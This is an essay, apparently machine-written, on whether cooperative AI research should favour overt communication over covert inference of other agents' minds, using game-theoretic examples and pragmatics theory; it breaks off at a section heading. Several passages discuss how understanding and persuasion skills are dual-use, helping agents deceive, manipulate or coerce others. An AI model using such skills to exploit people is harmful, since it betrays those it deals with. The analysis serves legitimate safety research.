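# Overt communication and covert inference as ways of understanding other agents

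## Two ways to learn what another agent thinks, and why the choice matters

Agents that deal with one another, whether people, firms, states or computer programs, often need to know what the other side believes, wants or intends. They can talk, with one asking and the other answering, or one announcing what it plans to do. Or one can watch the other, examine any traces it has left, and infer the answer without communicating. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give the example of two people who enjoy each other's company. They can compare calendars, or each can try to infer when the other might be free.

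Friends who want to meet should obviously compare calendars, but the best way to learn what another agent thinks is less obvious when the two have some reason to mislead each other. The question matters to cooperative AI, a young branch of research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Machines have to understand other agents to cooperate well with them, but the same understanding makes it easier to cheat them. If one way of gaining it helped cooperation more than cheating, researchers would have a reason to work on that one first.

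### Overt communication and covert inference

Overt communication means passing on information about one's beliefs, wants or intentions while intending the other party to recognise that one is doing so. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning". In the version that Moore adopts in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, a speaker who means something intends the hearer to respond in some way, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and does not intend to deceive the hearer about either intention. A host who wants a guest to drink could instead salt the food and quietly slide a glass into view. That may well work, but the host would have communicated nothing, because the plan can succeed without the guest noticing it.

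*Expression unleashed* (Heintz and Scott-Phillips, 2023) illustrates the same distinction with an example. Mary wants Peter to know that some berries are edible. She can eat some in his company and let him draw the conclusion, or she can catch his eye, mime eating and tap her tummy. In the second case she eats nothing, so Peter gets evidence only about what Mary wants him to believe, not about the berries themselves. This lets Mary convey almost anything, including things she could never demonstrate on the spot, but it also lets her lie.

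Covert inference means working out another agent's mental states from its behaviour or traces, without its taking part and usually without its knowing. It draws on theory of mind, which Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, defines as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to predict behaviour from them. AI researchers have worked for decades on a version of the problem called plan recognition, in which the task is to find an agent's goal from some of its actions. In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished two kinds of plan recognition. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) explains that in "keyhole" recognition the observer simply watches an agent going about its business, while in "intended" recognition the agent acts so that the observer will understand. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey by Stefano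 Albrecht and Peter Stone, classes the vast majority of current methods as keyhole recognition.

### Three questions inside one contrast

These definitions do not quite agree. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* separates the two kinds by whether the observed agent cooperates, while Albrecht and Stone separate them by whether it is aware of the observer. The two tests often give the same result, but they differ when the agent knows about the observer and deliberately gets in its way. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls this "obstructed" recognition.

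The contrast between overt and covert involves at least two questions about the target, the agent whose mind the other wants to know: whether it takes part and whether it knows it is being observed. A third question, which plan recognition leaves aside, is whether others can hold the target to what it conveyed. If a person says "I will be there at six" and has not arrived by seven, the listener has grounds for complaint, but not if the listener only inferred the time from the person's habits. The answer to all three questions is usually yes for plain speech and no for a hidden camera, but many everyday cases fall in between.

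| Case | Does the target take part? | Does it know? | Can others hold it to what it conveyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn signal | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not who is looking | Yes, the meaning is fixed |
| Deliberately readable movement | Yes | Yes | Hardly, it can deny having meant anything |
| Question asked under a pretext | Yes, by answering | It knows the question but not the purpose | To the answer, not to what the asker reads into it |
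| Published plan | Yes, at the time of publishing | It knows that people will read, not who or why | Yes, the wording is on record |

A turn signal is almost as overt as speech. Inching forward at a junction is less so, and Dafoe and colleagues report that this habit of human drivers has given self-driving cars trouble. The driver may want others to notice and give way, but can always claim that the car just rolled. Heintz and Scott-Phillips describe a dinner guest who wants more wine but thinks it rude to ask, so she moves her empty glass to where the hosts will come across it. She wants them to know that she would like more without realizing that she meant to tell them. Because of cases like this, Heintz and Scott-Phillips treat overtness as a matter of degree, which seems right.

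The same movement can even be overt toward one observer and opaque to another. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) describes a planning method for an agent watched by both friends and adversaries. The observers get coarse readings in which several actions or states look alike, so what each observer sees fits a set of possible goals. The agent chooses its actions so that a friend infers the set the agent wants to convey, while the set an adversary infers does not reveal the true goal.

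A question asked as a pretext involves both overt communication and covert inference. Suppose an interviewer asks a candidate about the weekend to find out whether there are children at home. The candidate openly communicates about the weekend, and the interviewer covertly infers something about the family from an answer prompted for that purpose. A published plan can also be used in both ways. A competitor who reads the launch date in it receives a message, while one who compares it with last year's plan and concludes that the company is short of money makes a covert inference from a public document.

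Whether an agent uses overt communication or covert inference doesn't determine whether it is behaving well. Grice's condition, as Moore states it, rules out deceiving the hearer about the intention to communicate, but an ordinary liar meets it because she wants the hearer to see what she is trying to get him to believe. Covert inference is often a kindness. Dafoe and colleagues want a self-driving car to judge whether a fast-walking pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it, and people wouldn't want the car to wait to be told. An observer who relies on inference can also be deceived. In another of Heintz and Scott-Phillips's cases, a criminal plants misleading clues at the scene, counting on the detective to trust inference over testimony.

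### Four capabilities for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues organise the cooperative AI agenda around four capabilities, introducing each with a problem that the previous one cannot solve.

Understanding comes first, because agents that misjudge each other's preferences can miss an outcome both would like. Some situations have several stable outcomes, and the parties need communication to settle on one. When the parties have reason to lie or break their word, communication fails and they need commitment, a way to bind themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so talk alone changes nothing. One player's enforceable promise to cooperate if and only if the other does would solve the problem. Institutions, the last of the four, are the conventions, norms and formal rules that support the other three, from driving on one side of the road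 to contract law.

Dafoe and colleagues present communication as one means to understanding, which they define very broadly. An agent understands when it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, another's behaviour, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. This does not require deliberate reasoning, so tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, counts even if blind evolution produced it. An agent may reach understanding by watching, by asking, or by neither. Anyone who wants research to favour overt communication is therefore choosing it over other ways of reaching understanding, such as covert inference.

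### A game that either route can solve

Dafoe and colleagues use what they call a one-sided assurance game to show why understanding matters, but the game leaves mostly open whether that understanding comes from communication or inference. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column strictly prefers C and would like Row to work on the same problem. Row is happy with either problem as long as Column works on it too. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

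| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better by choosing C, which brings 1 or 0.5 depending on Row's choice, than by choosing D, which always brings 0. Row's best choice depends on *p*, the probability Row gives to Column choosing C. For Row, C is worth *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) and D is worth 1 − *p*, so C is at least as good when 2.1*p* ≥ 1.1, that is, when *p* is at least 11/21, or about 0.52.

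Suppose Row starts with a 0.4 probability that Column will choose C. Row then expects 0.34 from C and 0.6 from D, so Row picks D. Column picks C, as always, and they get 0 and 0.5 instead of the 1 each they could have had. To change Row's mind, evidence must raise the odds on C from 2:3 to at least 11:10, so it must be at least 1.65 times as likely to occur if Column is going to choose C as if Column is not. That evidence could be a remark over coffee, "I'm starting on C", or something Row notices in a glance at the books on Column's desk, and the payoffs would be the same either way.

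Any argument for one route over the other must therefore rest on something other than the belief itself, such as how often that route produces correct beliefs, how much time or effort it takes, whether Column can now be held responsible for the belief, or what else Row can do with the skill that produced it.

The game also favors talk because Column wants Row to know the truth. A different Column might plan to work on D alone and want Row out of the way, and this Column would also say "C". If Row cannot tell the two apart, Row learns nothing from the remark, because both would be equally likely to make it. The books on the desk are then better evidence, at least until Column finds out that Row looks at them.

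### What talk needs, and where it fails

One requirement of communication is common ground, the background that the parties take each other to share. Signals are meaningless without it, and how much the parties need depends on the task. Dafoe and colleagues contrast the few unambiguous hand signs that scuba divers agree on with the open-ended richness of American Sign Language. A silent observer doesn't need common ground but still has to make assumptions. Methods that learn preferences from the behaviour of an agent that is oblivious or indifferent to the learner often need a good deal of prior knowledge to reach useful conclusions.

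In return, talk can create common knowledge, which private inference does not. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Strictly, the chain has no end, though Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two or three steps may be enough for humans, and that people treat eye contact as a shortcut. Row did not need common knowledge, because Column was going to choose C regardless. Hunters in a Stag Hunt do need it, or something close to it. Each wants to hunt stag if the other will and is better off hunting hare if not, so each must think about what the other expects. If one hunter silently works out that the other leans toward stag, the other doesn't know this. If one says "stag" and the other understands, both can hunt stag. However, more shared knowledge is not always better. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, players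 who know the length of the game, and know that the other knows, and so on for enough steps, can reason backwards from the last round and defect from the first.

Most real interactions are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the 144 distinct games that arise when two players with two options each rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is rare, yet research on game-playing AI has given it a great deal of attention. Mixed motives cause problems for cheap talk, which consists of messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind no one, and that the receiver cannot directly verify. Cheap talk tends to work better the more closely the parties' interests align. If two drivers are heading toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve,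 the one who hears "I'm going straight" may pretend not to have heard.

Some kinds of message are stronger. A costly signal, such as a good grade in an arduous course, persuades because it would be too hard to fake. Verifiable disclosure means revealing information in a form the receiver can check, so the sender cannot lie but may stay silent. Tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors, available after an accident, come close to this. All of these are overt, but they require such different amounts of trust from the receiver that anyone who prefers "communication" in general needs to specify which kind they mean.

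### Abilities that help both sides

Dafoe and colleagues write that better understanding of other agents is often essential for successful coercion, because it helps to know a target's weaknesses. They extend the point to communication. An agent that learns to communicate where interests conflict has to learn to send messages that others believe are honest, and to tell honesty from deception in the messages it receives. Both skills are also useful to a coercive agent. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work in the field, likewise warns that the ability to understand others can improve deception and manipulation as well as cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can identify cooperation-biased capabilities, which would help mutually beneficial cooperation more than coercion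 or exploitation, and they tentatively suggest skill at cheap talk.

One would advance such a capability first. Differential progress means advancing risk-reducing abilities ahead of risk-increasing ones. Nick Bostrom set out the technological version in his book *Superintelligence*, according to a post by Sandbrink and colleagues introducing their preprint on the concept. The preprint, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), proposes delaying or halting technologies that raise a risk while preferentially advancing defensive, safety or substitute technologies. The usual example, repeated in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, is that the number of road deaths depends partly on whether seat belts or fast cars arrive first. Because the emphasis is on relative timing, a programme can make differential progress without stopping anything. Applied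 to cooperation, it would mean advancing abilities that raise welfare across a wide range of settings ahead of abilities that also help an agent deceive or disempower others. The Foundation says there is no clear answer yet on how to do this in practice.

The choice between overt communication and covert inference now affects research funding. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and their partners announced a funding call worth up to $10 million (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The call, published by the Foundation as *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, notes that most groups of AI agents still work for a single principal, but that agents deployed by different actors are beginning to meet on shared infrastructure. In the Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli expects this to turn predominantly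 cooperative interactions into mixed-motive ones, where the choice matters more.

There are four broad positions on this choice. Some people think research should favour open communication because it helps cooperation more than exploitation. Others reply that understanding what someone says is already a form of mind-reading, so the two are largely one ability. A third, more practical view is that agents should infer what they can and ask only when the answer is worth the trouble of asking. A fourth view, common in economics, is that the method matters less than agents' incentives, which determine whether they tell the truth and what they do with what they learn.

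## The case for favouring open communication

On 10 March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, both researchers with ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave the Cooperative AI Foundation's online seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*. They argued that the Foundation should focus on skills that robustly improve social welfare rather than on dangerously dual-use ones. Their examples of dual-use skills included understanding other agents and making commitments. An agent that can bind itself to a peaceful agreement can also bind itself to a threat. They also presented early work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence, because without a measure nobody could tell whether progress was differential.

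The proposal does not distinguish overt communication from covert inference. Anyone who wants to favour overt communication on Clifton and Martin's grounds has to show that it is one of the robustly helpful skills. There are four arguments that it is. They concern the protection of different people, and some hold only for certain kinds of message.

### A listener can ignore what it hears

Dafoe and colleagues give one reason, in a single sentence, to think that skill at cheap talk is cooperation-biased: an agent can ignore a cheap-talk channel if listening does not benefit it on balance. Someone facing a threat backed by force cannot simply ignore it.

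*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows what it means to ignore a message. A firm called Rayco has two jobs to offer. One needs high ability, and the other would bore an able person, who would then do it badly. The applicant, Sally, knows her ability, but Rayco does not. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally has high ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
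| Sally has low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Rayco initially thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. Giving her the undemanding job is then worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, and giving her the demanding one is worth 0.5, so Rayco gives her the undemanding job if she says nothing. If she tells the truth and Rayco believes her, Rayco's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2 and hers from 0.5 to 1.5. She has no reason to lie, because a mistake by Rayco would hurt her too.

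In another equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party can gain by changing alone), Rayco ignores everything Sally says. Since her words have no effect, she may as well say things unrelated to her ability, and as long as she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd as a prediction about Sally and Rayco, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. It is still reassuring as a fallback, because a listener who ignores the speaker gets the same result as if nobody had spoken.

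The fallback matters when interests conflict. Suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. If her ability is low, she would get 2 from the job and Rayco would get 0. She will now say "my ability is high" whether or not it is. If Rayco understands this, it learns nothing from her statement, gives her the undemanding job and still averages 1.5, however well she communicates.

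The sentence in Dafoe and colleagues cites an experiment with learning agents, which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) report in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Several agents play games in which apples are the reward and greed pays in the short run but hurts the group. At each step every agent also sends a symbol, which the others receive at the next step. The symbols have no built-in meaning, and earlier work had found that selfish agents do not learn to use such a channel. So Jaques and colleagues gave the part of each agent that chooses symbols an extra reward for influence, the amount by which its symbol changes what the others do:

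*c* = Σ D_KL[ p(*a* | *m*, *s*) ‖ p(*a* | *s*) ]

Here p(*a* | *m*, *s*) is a listener's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s* after message *m*, and p(*a* | *s*) is the same probability averaged over the messages the speaker might have sent instead. D_KL measures how much the two distributions differ, and the sum runs over all listeners.

Rewarding an agent for influencing others could encourage manipulation, and Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may influence others through its actions in uncooperative ways. They give two reasons why messages are different. A listener doesn't have to act on a message, and the part of the listener that chooses actions learns only from the reward for collecting apples, so it will learn to respond to a symbol only if doing so brings in more apples.

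The results fit this account. For most of the training, groups with the influence reward collected more apples than groups without it. Listeners were selective, and a speaker's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn higher individual rewards, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This is rather weak evidence that listening caused the gain, since successful training could produce both good listeners and high scores. Jaques and colleagues add the larger caveat that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence over time, which may not hold in one-shot encounters.

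It also doesn't hold for a naive listener. In the version of the job game where Sally always wants the demanding job, a trusting Rayco believes her when she says "my ability is high" and gives her that job every time. Rayco then earns 0.5 on average instead of 1.5, while Sally gets 2 instead of 0.5. The message had no direct effect on payoffs, bound nobody, and could have been ignored, yet it still left Rayco worse off and Sally better off. Research that makes agents more persuasive will make this problem worse unless it also makes them better at recognising when to stop listening.

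The argument has a further problem when used against covert inference. Jaques and colleagues contrast messages with actions, some of which (such as blocking someone's path) affect others whether they pay attention or not. They do not compare messages with silent observation, and in the earlier game of the two researchers, Row can disregard the books on Column's desk as easily as anything Column says.

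### When knowing more makes a player worse off

The ignorability argument assumes that information is at worst useless. For someone deciding alone, this follows from a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s and that Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) restate in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*. One source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when garbling the first source's signals can reproduce the second's. Completely garbled signals are no more informative than silence, so a lone decision-maker who understands the source never loses by listening.

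A player in a game can do worse after learning a fact if everybody knows that it has learned it. In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu gives a case in which a player expects a payoff of 2 when it doesn't know some fact, 1 when it knows the fact and everybody knows that it does, and 3 when it knows the fact but the opponent thinks it doesn't.

The same payoffs arise when a shopkeeper decides whether to hire an assistant. If she works alone, she gets 1 and he gets 1 elsewhere. If she hires him and he is honest, both get 2. If he steals, he has time to open only one of two boxes, one holding 3 and the other nothing, and she gets 0 either way. If he doesn't know which box is full, he expects 1.5 from stealing, so he stays honest and she hires him. If someone tells him in front of her which box is full, she knows he would steal, so she works alone and both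 get 1 instead of 2. If he finds out secretly, she hires him and he steals, which gives him 3 and her 0.

The assistant cannot solve his problem by promising to ignore what he heard, because once hired he would want to use it and nothing would bind him to the promise. He would have to cover his ears where she could see him. People seem to understand this. In the laboratory experiment *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025), paired participants could each find out for free which of two games they were about to play, and each learned before the game began whether the other had chosen to find out. Participants recognised that openly declining the information could lead the other player to cooperate more.

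In a well-known example from 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that if everyone learns whose house is going to burn down before anyone has bought insurance, nobody can insure against fire. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) considers an outsider, called the maven, who takes no part in a game but knows something that matters to the players and influences them entirely by overt communication. The paper measures the maven's power to manipulate the game by the set of outcomes the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players.

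Lehrer and Rosenberg point out that extra information can never lower a player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. For other games, *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who does not, or nobody. Some of these effects appear even in coordination games, so the zero-sum guarantee does not extend to the mixed-motive and common-interest settings that cooperative AI is about.

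Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to how theorists usually reach such conclusions. They compare an equilibrium of a game with an ignorant player to an equilibrium of a different game, in which that player is informed. Neyman places both situations inside one larger game and improves one player's information while everyone else's stays the same. He shows that this player cannot end up worse off. The shopkeeper story is consistent with this result, since the assistant loses only because the shopkeeper knows what he knows.

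Neyman's result restores the value of information, but it is awkward for advocates of open communication because learning is guaranteed not to hurt the learner only when nobody else notices it. Selfish agents therefore have a standing reason to prefer covert inference, which the shopkeeper has reason to fear.

### The target can keep quiet

The freedom to ignore messages protects receivers, so it doesn't help an agent whose mind is being read by another agent seeking to exploit it. The freedom to say nothing might help. Either party to a conversation can withhold an answer or end the exchange, whereas only the observer can stop silent inference.

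A game from Farrell and Rabin shows the value of this freedom. Sally now knows which of two tasks is efficient. Rayco can hire her for either task, or as a well-paid manager who chooses the task herself.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 is efficient | 2, 5 | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |
| Task 2 is efficient | 1, −2 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Rayco thinks the tasks are equally likely to suit Sally, hiring her for a particular job is worth 1.5 to Rayco and hiring her as manager is worth 3. So Sally doesn't say which task suits her, becomes manager and gets 3. If she told Rayco, it would hire her for the right job and she would get 2. In theory there is also an equilibrium in which she reveals everything, but Farrell and Rabin find it implausible because Rayco would have to take "I won't tell you" to mean one of the tasks.

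Suppose that Rayco reads Sally's notebooks instead of asking her, and comes to think with probability *q* that it has found the efficient task. Hiring her for that task gives Rayco an expected payoff of 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 7*q* − 2, which exceeds the 3 it gets from hiring her as a manager once *q* is above 5/7, about 0.71. Sally's expected payoff falls from 3 to 1 + *q*. Their combined payoff is 8*q* − 1, which exceeds the total of 6 from hiring her as a manager only when *q* is above 7/8. Between these two thresholds, Rayco gains by acting on its guess, but Sally loses more than Rayco gains. If Rayco is 80% sure, for instance, it gains 0.6 and Sally loses 1.2.

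These numbers partly support the argument. If Rayco were certain, the total would be 7, so Sally's silence would protect her salary but leave the pair worse off. Control over disclosure helps anyone with something to hide, including the seller of a car with a bad gearbox, but it can also harm the people who use it. Farrell and Rabin observe that communication often fails because each party thinks secrecy is desirable, but would not think so if it knew what the other knew.

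People who communicate openly can also control what they disclose by sharing only part of what they know. For example, a mediator can question each side in private and promise to pass on only part of what it says, depending on the other side's answers. Dafoe and colleagues describe arrangements called structured transparency, often built with cryptography, in which the owner of information lets others use it for one narrow purpose but otherwise keeps it private. Medical researchers could use such an arrangement to learn from many people's health data without seeing the records. An observer who makes inferences in secret cannot offer such terms without giving up that secrecy.

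The protection is incomplete. A refusal to answer can give something away, and a clever questioner may learn more from an answer than the speaker meant to reveal. The protection also depends on what else the other side can do. Sally's silence protected her only as long as Rayco could not read her notebooks, so the argument supports limiting covert inference at least as much as it supports improving communication.

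### One announcement informs both sides

The common knowledge that talk creates can make cooperation worth the risk. In the Stag Hunt that Dafoe and colleagues use, a hunter who hunts stag gets 1 if the other hunter does too and −1.2 if not, while a hunter who hunts hare gets 0 either way. If *p* is the probability that the other hunts stag, the expected value of hunting stag is *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), or 2.2*p* − 1.2, which is at least 0 when *p* is at least 6/11, about 0.55.

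Knowing each other's preferences is not enough to get two hunters to 6/11, because both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes. Suppose one hunter correctly concludes that the other would hunt stag if he were sure she would join him. She still has to judge whether he is sure. More watching won't settle that, because he is missing a belief about what she will do.

If she says "stag", he has a reason to hunt stag, and she knows it. He doesn't have to trust her completely, since a 6/11 chance that she means it is enough. If she expects him to act on her words, she also has a reason to do as she said. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing.

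Silent coordination can succeed and still leave people worse off than a short remark would. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a poor one at the railway station. Meeting at a good one is worth 3 to each, and meeting at the station is worth 1. If they cannot talk, both may reason that the station is the obvious place to find each other. Each then predicts the other correctly, but they get 1 each instead of the 3 they would have got if one had said, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Talk helps less when both speak and disagree about where to go. Two people who want to spend the evening together may each announce a different event, which leaves them without a plan. Farrell and Rabin admit that a rigid convention may serve such a couple better.

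Robert Aumann's objection, published in 1990, goes deeper. He used a version of the hunt with these payoffs:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting stag is now worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least 7/8 likely to do the same. Aumann was bothered that a hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag but 7 if they both hunt rabbits. Artemis would therefore like Calliope to believe "I plan to hunt stag" whether or not it is true. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the message is self-committing but not self-signalling, since a self-signalling message is one that the speaker wants the listener to believe if and only if it is true. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag tells the players nothing about what either will do.

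The table in Dafoe and colleagues happens to avoid this difficulty. Hunting hare yields 0 there whatever the other hunter does, so someone who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by misleading the other into hunting stag, and gains nothing by being honest either. This makes the example favourable to open communication. Someone who intends to skip shared work usually still prefers that the others turn up, as in Aumann's case.

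Joseph Farrell discussed the criticism in 1988, before Aumann published it. He found it compelling if a player has already decided on her move when she speaks, but thought matters were "rather unclear" if she speaks first and decides afterwards. Later, with Rabin, he accepted that Aumann's reasoning had force but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to get Artemis and Calliope to hunt the stag.

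Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested both ideas on students in Barcelona, who played anonymously for money and changed partners every round. One member of each pair sent a written message naming the action she intended to take. Charness used three sets of payoffs with the structure that worried Aumann. Depending on the payoffs, the efficient action was worth choosing only if the probability that the partner would also choose it was at least 2/3 to 7/8. When senders wrote the message before choosing an action, they announced the efficient one in 315 of 330 cases, and both players then took it 90% of the time. Without messages, pairs reached the efficient outcome only 19% of the time. When both players knew that the sender had chosen before writing, an announcement of the efficient action led to the efficient outcome 46% of the time, and the results did not differ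 significantly from those without messages.

Payoffs were the same whether players chose their message or their move first, so Aumann's reasoning should have applied equally to both orders, but it didn't. Perhaps a speaker who is still undecided persuades herself to follow the plan, and the listener counts on this. The evidence is mixed, however. In an earlier experiment that Charness describes, both players sent messages at the same time. They announced the efficient action 81% of the time and took it 42% of the time, which was still well above the 19% without messages. On the whole, Farrell and Rabin's hunch has held up for people. It is less clear that it would hold for a program that chooses its move before composing a message, since Charness found talk to be of little use in that order.

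### Others can hold a speaker to a declaration

If Artemis tells Calliope she will hunt stag and then hunts rabbits, Calliope can fairly complain, which she could not do if she had merely guessed Artemis's plan wrong. The philosopher Richard Moran made this difference central to his account of testimony. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he argued that a speaker who tells someone something gives the listener her assurance that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. She therefore does more than supply evidence, as a footprint might.

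Being able to hold someone responsible helps more than the two parties involved. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that an agent can put up as collateral when it deals with strangers, and rating systems can record whether an agent kept its side of past bargains. Such a system can compare a declaration with what happened. When an observer's private guess turns out wrong, however, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the target was misleading or the observer made a mistake.

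An assurance is not worth much if breaking it has no consequences. Charness also had students exchange his written messages in a Prisoner's Dilemma, to test whether the messages had worked as an implied contract because they were in writing. Most senders announced cooperation, but nearly everyone defected. The players never learned whom they had faced, so they could not hold each other to their word. Accountability needs lasting identities and a record that others can consult, but agents who know they will be held to their words may say less or speak vaguely.

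Still, a community whose members declare their plans can add enforcement later. If it starts keeping records next year, it can use them to hold members to whatever they announce from then on. It could not do this if its members only inferred one another's plans, because there would be no declarations to enforce.

When speakers are held accountable for what they say, however, their communication is no longer cheap talk. A listener can safely ignore cheap talk because the words have no force of their own. Holding a speaker to her words gives them force, and a declaration with force can be a threat. If a driver in a game of chicken announces that he will go straight and throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other driver would be foolish to ignore him. This is the coercive side of commitment that Clifton and Martin warned about. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments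 such as legal contracts, which take effect only when all the parties consent, may favour cooperation more than commitments an agent can make alone. A research programme that followed this suggestion would favour declarations that the other side has agreed to rely on, rather than open communication in general.

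## The view that communication is itself a form of mind-reading

Many philosophers and linguists think that communication is a form of mind-reading, whereas the four arguments for favouring open communication treat the two as distinct. On the philosophers' and linguists' view, a listener understands a remark by working out what the speaker intends, and a speaker chooses her words by working out how the listener will interpret them. If they are right, research that makes agents better at communicating openly will also make them better at covertly inferring what others think.

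### Telling and letting someone know

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) begins with two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles, and three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But three rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang by mistake. Grice called this second kind of meaning "nonnatural" and wanted to know what it consists of.

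Intending to make someone believe something is not enough to count as telling them, as the criminal with the planted clues shows. Being open about the intention isn't enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. Grice counts that as openly letting her know, not as telling her.

Grice uses a photograph and a drawing to identify the missing condition for meaning something by an act. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, Mr X will become suspicious, just as he would if he had found it lying in his room. A drawing of the same scene affects what he believes only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him rather than a doodle. So a person means something by an act when she intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.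 A policeman who waves at a car to stop it means something by the wave, but one who stands in its way does not mean anything by standing there.

Grice adds that the audience must be able to control the effect. If a grunt made a man blush whenever he recognised it, the grunt would mean nothing, because it would cause the blush without giving him a reason for it. The listener's freedom to disregard a message, which is central to the case for cheap talk, is thus part of what makes it a message. But the listener also needs theory of mind to identify the speaker's intention. On Grice's account, telling someone something differs from being watched by them mostly in what the speaker wants to happen, since a listener and an observer do much the same thing.

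### Words as evidence of what a speaker intends

Sperber and Wilson argue in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading* that listeners must infer part of what a speaker means, because decoding her words does not give them all of it. They accept that some communication needs only a shared code, which one party uses to encode a message and the other uses to decode it. Bees dance to indicate where nectar is, and neither the dancer nor its audience needs any idea of minds. Human speech is partly a code too, but the words often leave the speaker's meaning open. A student who answers "I've had a lot to do recently" when a teacher asks about his essay has not literally said whether he handed it in. "Coffee will be served in the lounge" could be an assertion, a request or a guess, and "now" may mean this second or this year.

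In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber argue that a communicator provides evidence of her intention and the audience infers the intention from it. Sometimes there is nothing to decode, as when a guest holds up a full glass to show that her host needn't open another bottle. Listeners choose among the many things a speaker could mean by looking for relevance, which means gaining a lot of new understanding for little effort. They start with the interpretation that comes to mind most easily, and they are entitled to do so because a speaker who asks for attention implies that her message is worth it.

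Thom Scott-Phillips took this further in *Speaking Our Minds*, arguing that linguistic communication is made possible by the ability to reason about other people's mental states, not by the linguistic code. Heintz and Scott-Phillips later extended the claim beyond language, to painting, exaggerated displays of affection and the tiny movements that help people coordinate. They argue that communication is normally limited to narrow domains where it benefits both sides on average, and that humans escape this limit because they can express and recognise intentions. This makes it harder to argue that open communication favours cooperation, because a signal is usually worth heeding if it survives only where it benefits both sides, and human speech is not restricted in that way.

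Sperber and Wilson cite evidence that communication and mind-reading are linked. Children's skill at working out what words refer to correlates with their performance on false-belief tasks, which test whether a child grasps that someone else can be mistaken. Understanding irony correlates with the ability to reason about beliefs about beliefs. These correlations do not show that a single ability underlies both, however. Sperber and Wilson once treated comprehension as general mind-reading applied to speech, but later argued that it has a dedicated mechanism, which evolved as a specialisation of mind-reading.

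Sperber and Wilson argue that the usual way of explaining an action fails for utterances. An observer normally looks for an effect that the agent could foresee and would want, and assumes that the agent was aiming at it. But the effect a speaker wants is for the listener to recognize her intention, so he cannot identify that effect before he has understood her. If Sperber and Wilson are right, comprehension and covert inference are closely related, but improving one would not necessarily improve the other.

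### Three faces and one word

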